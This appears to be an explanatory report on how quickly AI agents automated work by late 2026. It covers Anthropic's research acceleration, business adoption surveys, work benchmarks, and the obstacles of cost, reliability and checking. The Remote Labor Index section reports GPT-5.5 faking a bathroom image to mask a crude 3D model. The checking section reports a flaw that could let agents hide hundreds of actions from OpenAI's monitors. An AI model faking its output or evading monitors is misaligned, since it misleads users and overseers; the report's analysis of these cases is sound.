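METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high. The index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But the pace could soon exceed the estimate if agents take over more of the research. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

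Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic's public accounts before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. These disagreements give METR's November findings some weight as an independent review, even though most of the evidence is missing.

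### From twelve times to two

The estimates for Anthropic are smaller for the company's AI models than for individual workers. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled it.

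| What is measured at Anthropic | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity as staff see it | about 12 times | Informal polls, October 2026 |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Company records, second quarter of 2026 |
| A researcher's total output | over 2 times | Kwa's models |
| Pace of model improvement | 1.9 times | Anthropic's capability index |

Kwa assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, because the developers in the GitHub study wrote 17 times as many lines but made only 30% more releases. He also says others at METR disagree with him. The last row does not rely on his calculation, and it is the most informative of the four because it measures a result. But that result is a set of benchmark scores, so it does not show how much better the models became at ordinary work.

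### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, an 80% share would mean that the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about two-thirds faster. If the share were 50%, the pace without AI would be 1.5, and AI would be making progress only a third faster.

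The share seems to have grown during the year. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic has said the same about Mythos Preview, the model it tested in early 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time.

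In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to its own index of automation. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading, so the figure relies on AI judgment, as OpenAI's success rates do.

The 26% figure can be consistent with METR's report. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. The 26% covers work that AI leads under supervision, which is less than doing it alone, and that work may be less important than the rest. OpenAI's figures show how this could happen, with agents handling most of the monitoring while people supply nearly all the core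 ideas.

Extending the index in a straight line is therefore risky. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, did so and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. If Claude took over the easiest work first, each further quarter will be harder than the last. But METR heard of early signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own, so a slowdown is not certain.

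The main objection to METR's 80% is that Anthropic was also spending more. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to a faster rise in spending and other resources but don't determine how much AI itself contributed. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and that much of its faster progress was catching up.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the faster progress. That computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would produce progress at the same rate. But Anthropic could also have spent more on researchers, experiments or data, and METR's published findings don't establish how much these contributed.

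The two explanations also overlap, because agents cost money. When a company spends more on running agents and its research speeds up, an economist can attribute the gain to spending, METR can attribute it to AI, and both can be right. Separating the two would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had spent the same money on people and experiments instead. METR saw the company's headcount and agent spending, but the public has no figures for making that comparison.

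## How much work did other firms hand to AI agents?

Few firms outside the AI industry publish records of the work their agents complete, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys of managers and tests built from real jobs. By November 2026, a quarter of US businesses used AI for any purpose. Large companies were further ahead, and 40% of those in a McKinsey survey had moved agents beyond trials. Most firms still reported little or no effect on profits, productivity or jobs.

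### The Census Bureau's count

The best measure of uptake among US businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks.

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Willison (2026), compares three ways the Bureau has asked businesses about AI. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then changed this phrase to "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

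In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note on the form that this was formerly called AI. The examples also changed and now include generating marketing material and writing code.

The table gives the first and last readings for each wording. The readings for the second and third wordings come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Bureau's results.

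| Question | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (autumn 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (16 November 2025) | 24.6% (4 October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (18 October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

The figure rose by about seven percentage points when the wording first changed, slightly more than it had risen in two years. A little of that may be real growth, because a government shutdown left a gap between the two series. But if the two are joined into one line, most of the apparent surge in autumn 2025 comes from the new wording.

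The second change made little difference. The reading fell by 0.4 points, less than the 1.4-point drop between two ordinary surveys early in the year.

Uptake sped up during 2026. Measured by the "any business function" question, it rose 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. This was still slower than among programmers, where uptake in established GitHub projects rose about four points in six weeks.

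Businesses have become good at predicting their own AI use. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

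These figures count every business equally, regardless of size. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. A firm counts as a user if a single department uses AI, so not all of those workers necessarily used it.

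A short-term fall in the series has been mistaken for a lasting decline before. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large firms giving up on AI, with use among those with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. But on the broader question, use among the same group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. Because the wording changed, it's impossible to say when the dip ended.

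### From any use to agents at scale

Surveys taken within a few months of each other have put AI use at anything from 18% to nearly 90%. Much of the difference comes from who answers and what counts as use.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure, that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, with a survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November. Both can be right, since many people use chatbots at work that their employer hasn't adopted, and the manager filling in the Census form may not know about it.

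Senior executives report even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but averaged only an hour and a half a week.

McKinsey's survey is more useful for measuring agent use because it separates trials from wider use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected from 1,719 people worldwide between 4 May and 8 June. It defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

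| What the respondent reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Regular use of AI in at least one business function | nearly 90% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, smaller firms | 22% |
| Scaling agents in information technology (IT), all firms | 12% |
| Scaling agents in manufacturing, all firms | 3% |

"Scaling" means that a firm has moved beyond experiments and pilot projects with agents. The share of large firms that were scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller firms hardly changed. Among large firms, the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%. So most of the growth came from large firms that had already tried agents in 2025 and then extended their use.

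Other firms' use of agents was still fairly limited. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the share of survey respondents scaling agents was highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. A rough calculation reconciles these low figures with the 40%. About 29% of all respondents were scaling agents somewhere, and the shares for the 11 functions add up to 84%, so a firm that was scaling agents did so in about three functions on average.

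Software engineering ranks only third because few firms outside the technology industry write much software. Technology firms were much more likely to be scaling agents in software engineering. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing itself with coding agents.

Even the answer "scaling" doesn't show how much work a company's agents finish alone. A company whose agents answer a tenth of its IT requests would give McKinsey the same reply as one whose agents answer nearly all of them. A system that can carry out several steps on its own also counts as an agent even if a person checks each result. None of these surveys measures how often firms accept an agent's work without correction, which OpenAI does measure for its own researchers.

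### Why surveys from interested companies run high

Companies that promote AI or advise on it often report much higher uptake than the Census Bureau does. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers one such survey, by Goldman Sachs. The Census figure for businesses with one to four employees was about 23% in the same season.

Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small businesses. Owners who apply for a growth course are presumably more ambitious than most and more likely to try new tools. The course also introduces them to one another and gives them access to the bank's advice. According to the report, the results describe only the businesses surveyed.

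People who use AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. If 25 of every 100 businesses use AI and are three times as likely to reply as the rest, they would send as many replies as the 75 non-users. Measured uptake would then be 50%, even if everyone answered honestly.

Measured AI adoption can depend as much on the definition of use as on the sample. In a survey by the business publisher PYMNTS (*New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*), 88% of small businesses had used AI at some point, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently. Any of the three could be reported as the adoption rate. The Census Bureau counts only use in the previous two weeks, which excludes a business that tried a chatbot once several months earlier.

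In response to Goldman Sachs's own follow-up question, a much smaller share of the businesses surveyed, only 15%, said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and many of its respondents are top executives, so its percentages are probably too high for firms in general. The change between its 2025 and 2026 figures is more reliable than either year's level, because the same biases affect both.

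### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Tests of professional work can show how much agents would finish alone if firms let them. The two best-known tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and gave very different impressions of how much that is.

OpenAI built GDPval from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the necessary files. For each task, the AI model produces a deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. An expert from the same occupation compares it with one made by a professional. The expert isn't told which is which, and judges whether one is better or the two are equally good.

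The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so ties push the score for equal quality above 50%. If a model and a professional are equally good and a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the model wins 40%, ties 20% and scores 60%. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 85% of the work in those occupations.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and audio work. Each project includes the brief, the client's files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported.

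Three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 fields |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
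| Success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Reviewers think a client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest published best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and OpenAI has not published a comparable score since. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, OpenAI was using an internal second version of GDPval with longer projects, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

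Scale Labs listed the latest Remote Labor Index scores in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25%, or 51 of the 240 projects, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%, or 50 projects. The best agent at the index's launch had managed six.

### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, but reviewers accepted only 6.25% of its freelance projects. Because the same model took both tests, most of that difference must come from the tests themselves.

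The results don't support project length as the explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take people longer, and may rise slightly. AI models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. The center concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon for this kind of work, so METR's method doesn't extend to it.

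The kind of work is a better explanation. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a language model can write directly. Many freelance projects require the agent to operate design or video software and notice when something looks wrong. At launch, the few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Reviewers judged 46% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and some were both. Other failures included corrupt files and a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

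GDPval's tasks also leave the model less of the difficult preparation, because the professionals who wrote them had already decided what information it would need and what it should produce. Freelance briefs are less tidy because clients wrote them to hire a person. Both tests still leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Scale Labs, for example, excluded projects that required talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to accompany real gains in usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole occupations.

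The rise from six projects to 51 in a year means the number doubled about every four months, similar to the pace of METR's time horizons. Some of the increase came from larger budgets and better tools. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5, with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. A firm could buy the same setup, so the higher scores fairly measure what was possible in 2026, but they exaggerate how much the models improved.

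The scores are still too low for a client to rely on an agent alone. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July. If it had spent its full $150 budget on each project, a client would have paid about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The client would also have had to find the acceptable results among the bad ones.

That last step is difficult to automate, as the center found when it tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human ratings of four earlier systems, whose work people accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.25% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. An AI judge that can't use the design software well enough to inspect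 the model will miss this.

The error also exaggerates the improvement over earlier systems. Performance rose about sixfold according to the AI judge but little more than doubled according to human reviewers. OpenAI's success rates for its own researchers also rely on an AI classifier. Software and research tasks may be easier for such a classifier to check than animations, but the same kind of error could still exaggerate agents' improvement on them.

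Epoch AI's test on its own office work falls between the two benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard it expects of an employee.

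A model can therefore get about two-thirds of the marks and still leave a person with work to do on every task. Whether using the model saves time depends on how long that person takes to find and fix the remaining third. A supervisor may prefer a report with obvious gaps to a finished one with a hidden mistake.

### Profits and productivity

People are much more likely to report that AI helps their own work than that it adds to their organisation's profit. Of McKinsey's respondents who use AI in their jobs, 80% say it has made them more productive. But only 37% say it has contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, even though many more large firms have begun scaling agents since. The share who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant is also unchanged, at 6%.

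Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues say AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. How little they use AI themselves may explain why. If AI doubled what an executive achieved in an hour and a half a week, the gain would be about 4% of a 40-hour week. A gain that small would be hard to detect in a company's results, even if the executive easily noticed it.

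The paper, published in February 2026, also covers three years when AI tools were mostly chatbots. Agents had little time to affect these firms, so the finding is weak evidence of how agents will affect firms in the future. McKinsey's survey is a few months newer and captures more of the spread of agents, but it still shows no increase in the share of firms reporting higher profits.

A yes-or-no question may miss growth among firms that already benefit. A company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 3% would count towards the 37% in both years. Companies can also pass the benefit on to customers through better products or lower prices. Even so, if agents were transforming ordinary companies, the share reporting at least some profit from AI should have risen along with the share scaling agents.

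The savings firms report from AI don't closely match where they use agents. McKinsey's respondents most often report lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Agents are rarest in manufacturing, so the savings there probably come from other kinds of AI, such as systems that predict demand or inspect products. A rise in reported savings therefore might not come from agents.

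Nearly three-quarters of the 6% of companies with the largest gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey treats this as a lesson for other companies, but the top group contains only 92 respondents, and well-run firms may be better at both reorganising and making money. The top firms were also more likely than others to report that costs had limited their use of coding agents. About one in five of all respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

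The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and reducing employment by 0.7%. These effects are small compared with the more than twofold gain in researchers' output that Kwa's models imply for Anthropic. They may also be overestimates, because although firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI, McKinsey's figures on jobs show that they are not good at predicting its effects.

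### Jobs and young workers

In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at firms using AI expected it to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The share expecting a reduction over the following year still rose to 39%.

Small businesses also report few job cuts. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% said they had reduced it, and 5% said they had added positions. These owners are unusual, but their answers agree with what larger firms told McKinsey.

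Freelancers would probably feel the effects early, because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found demand shifting between kinds of freelance work, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. This growth doesn't show whether freelancers as a group gained or lost, and both companies benefit from favourable findings.

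Surveys about workforce size can also miss a decline in hiring. A company that stops recruiting graduates but lays nobody off may shrink so slowly that its managers report no change. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. This would mostly hurt people looking for their first job, and current employees might not notice it.

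In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

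They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. Other causes are possible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, and junior staff are usually the first to suffer. The fall also began before coding agents were common, so if AI caused it, chatbots and early programming assistants were enough. At the time, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment at their own firms.

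## Which obstacles weakened, which lasted and which returned?

Agents improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but most firms outside the AI industry noticed little change in their profits or staffing. This is partly because even a capable agent faces several kinds of obstacles to finishing useful work, and only some of them weakened.

| Obstacle | How it blocks automation | By December 2026 |
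|---|---|---|
| Length of work | The agent loses track, so a person must divide the job into small pieces | Weakened |
| Connection to tools | The agent cannot operate the software the job requires | Weakened, less so inside companies |
| Willingness to delegate | People prefer to do the work themselves | Weakened, at least among programmers |
| Price | The agent costs too much to run | Partly weakened |
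| Reliability | The agent fails too often or too unpredictably | Lasted |
| Checking | People spend the time they saved on reviewing the results | Lasted |
| Judgement | The agent chooses badly where nobody can quickly tell good choices from bad | Lasted |
| Data and processes | The agent cannot find what it needs, or the rest of the process stays slow | Lasted |
| Permission | A company forbids the agent to act | Returned |

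### Length of work

An agent that loses track after five minutes needs someone to divide an eight-hour job into about 100 pieces. If each handover takes three minutes, the handovers alone take almost five hours. An agent that can work for two hours at a time needs the job divided into only four pieces.

Limited endurance weakened more than any other obstacle. On METR's tests, the best models' 50% horizon (the length of task they complete half the time) grew from minutes at the start of 2024 to at least 16 hours in 2026. In OpenAI's records of real work, it had reached only about two hours by October, and the 80% horizon was still only minutes. Endurance is therefore no longer the main limit for these agents, which can keep working for hours but fail in too many of their attempts.

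### Tools and company systems

A language model on its own only produces text. To change a customer's order, an agent has to either operate the screen as a person would or send commands through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program control another.

Agents used to be poor at operating screens, but they have become better and faster. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites where they look up information and edit pages, their success rate rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's summary of Stanford's AI Index. In OpenAI's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of a computer-use benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations.

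Screen control matters because much older business software has no modern API. The consulting firm Deloitte reported that most agents still depended on APIs and conventional data systems, and cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 40% of agent projects would fail by 2027 because old systems could not support them. A forecast is weak evidence, but in Deloitte's 2026 survey of business leaders, 67% named the cost and complexity of integration as an obstacle. Better models don't remove all of that cost, because someone still has to set up accounts, decide what each agent may see and maintain the connections.

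### Willingness to delegate

Programmers' reluctance to use agents faded quickly, and their use of agents roughly doubled between Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys. By early 2026, METR had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI.

There is less evidence for other occupations. In the same Deloitte survey, 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. But 70% said their inability to trust and govern agents was holding them back. An employee may be happy to delegate a task while the employer, who is responsible for the consequences, refuses to allow it.

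### Price

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The price of a token is only one part of the cost of finished work. If someone repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Token prices can fall while finished work becomes more expensive. If the price per token falls by 40% but a new model uses twice as many tokens, each attempt costs 20% more.

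Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, accounted for token use by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning before answering. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

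*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price of AI models depends on their quality, then tracks the price of constant quality as better models appear. Statistical agencies use the same method for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models in the study rose slightly, so the whole decline came from buyers getting more capable models for similar prices. The quality-adjusted price did not fall during the first half of 2026.

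Zhu could not establish whether the cost per completed task fell, because he had only one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His result doesn't disprove Epoch AI's estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, since his task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest for their level in Epoch's data.

The studies also describe different buyers. A firm that always switches to the cheapest adequate model benefits from the rapid price falls that Epoch and Gundlach et al. measured. A firm that always buys the best model may see its bill rise. OpenAI's November releases illustrate the first case. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6.2 Sol about level with GPT-6 Astra, which was 11 weeks older. Sol cost an average of $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for the older model, according to Mynavi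 News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the new models, cost $4.00 per task, 36% less than its predecessor. OpenAI had cut its main token prices by only 20%, so the rest of the saving came from using fewer tokens and a larger discount on input the model had already processed.

Spending on the best models has risen partly because they are doing longer tasks. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by helping models use longer outputs well, and longer outputs cost more. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, therefore compares costs with human wages for the same work. On tasks of the length that the best models complete half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as they improved.

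If that estimate is right, price is a minor obstacle for software tasks like METR's. It matters more for work that agents rarely finish. Claude Fable 5 succeeded so rarely on the Remote Labor Index that, at its full budget, an acceptable project would have cost more than hiring a freelancer.

### Reliability

A firm that leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to give consistent results, cope with reworded requests and recognise when it has probably failed, as well as score well on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured these properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used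 only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the best accuracy on GAIA had risen from about 20% to 74.5%, according to the AI Index.

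Consistency, one of the weakest areas, is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. Take two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task and scores 0.04. Users can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, whereas any result from the other may be wrong.

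However, this measure can hide useful progress. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. A newer model that completes the task three times out of five scores only 0.04, although most users would prefer it. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts.

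Newer models are better calibrated about their own success, which means that when they are 80% confident about a task, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But they are not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures, which calibration doesn't require. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports are useless for deciding which results to check. Newer models generally separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but they showed no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse.

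The tests cover a small range of work, use only one scaffold per benchmark, and predate the models released in autumn 2026. In OpenAI's records from October, success on longer tasks rose much faster than the estimated 80% horizon, which suggests that the problem persisted.

### How errors add up

Small error rates matter because agents take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time.

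This calculation treats every error as fatal, but agents often notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent makes an error on a share *e* of steps and repairs a share *r* of those errors, its chance of success becomes

$$P = \left[1 - e(1-r)\right]^n$$

| Errors per step | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% |
| 1% | Half | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% |
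| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Error repair helps explain why agents got so far in programming, where a failed test reveals the mistake and the agent can undo its change. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models already coped well when a tool failed, which usually produces an error message, but were much worse at noticing failures without a clear signal. Repair comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or refunded the wrong customer. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, although newer models broke the rules less often overall.

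Agents' failures are also more concentrated in particular tasks than they would be if every step carried the same independent risk. Under that assumption, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

The remaining errors matter less when someone can check the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Coding agents could spread despite their errors because programmers can reject a bad change. When a customer-service agent answers the public directly, nobody reviews its answers first. A 90% success rate that was enough for wide adoption in one job may therefore be far too low for automation in another.

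### Checking the work

The combined cost of checking and redoing work can be much higher than the cost of the agent. Take a task that an agent attempts for 3% of what a person would cost, with a 50% chance of success. A person checks every result, which takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and redoes the failures by hand. With the cost of doing everything by hand as 100, the total is 73:

| | Agent | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
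|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 20 | 50 | 73 |
| Agent is free | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Checking is twice as fast | 3 | 10 | 50 | 63 |
| Success rises to 80% | 3 | 20 | 20 | 43 |

Even a free agent would reduce the total by only three points. Faster checking saves more, and higher reliability saves most of all.

By 2026 human review had become a bottleneck in software development. Managers expected this to continue. A vice president of engineering told Deloitte that at least 30% to 40% of staff time would shift to watching agents.

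Firms can automate some of the checking, but automated tests miss problems. In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment said at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) presents this as a sign of unresolved gaps in testing. But even a low failure rate could produce a figure this high. If a firm releases 100 changes a year and each has a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

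Automated checking also takes computing power and staff time. OpenAI's software for detecting unauthorised actions by its agents adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff still have to investigate the serious alerts. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

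Checking AI work remained an obstacle in 2026, and automation has so far reduced but not removed it. A firm that replaces a human reviewer with an AI one still needs to know how often the AI is wrong. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, for example, accepted more than twice as much freelance work as people did.

### Judgement where feedback is slow

Training works much less well when feedback is slow. If it takes six months to learn whether a decision was right, a year provides two rounds of feedback, and other events may have affected both results. This applies to choosing a research project, hiring someone and setting a company's strategy. People also learn slowly from these decisions, but they can draw on years of experience in the same organisation.

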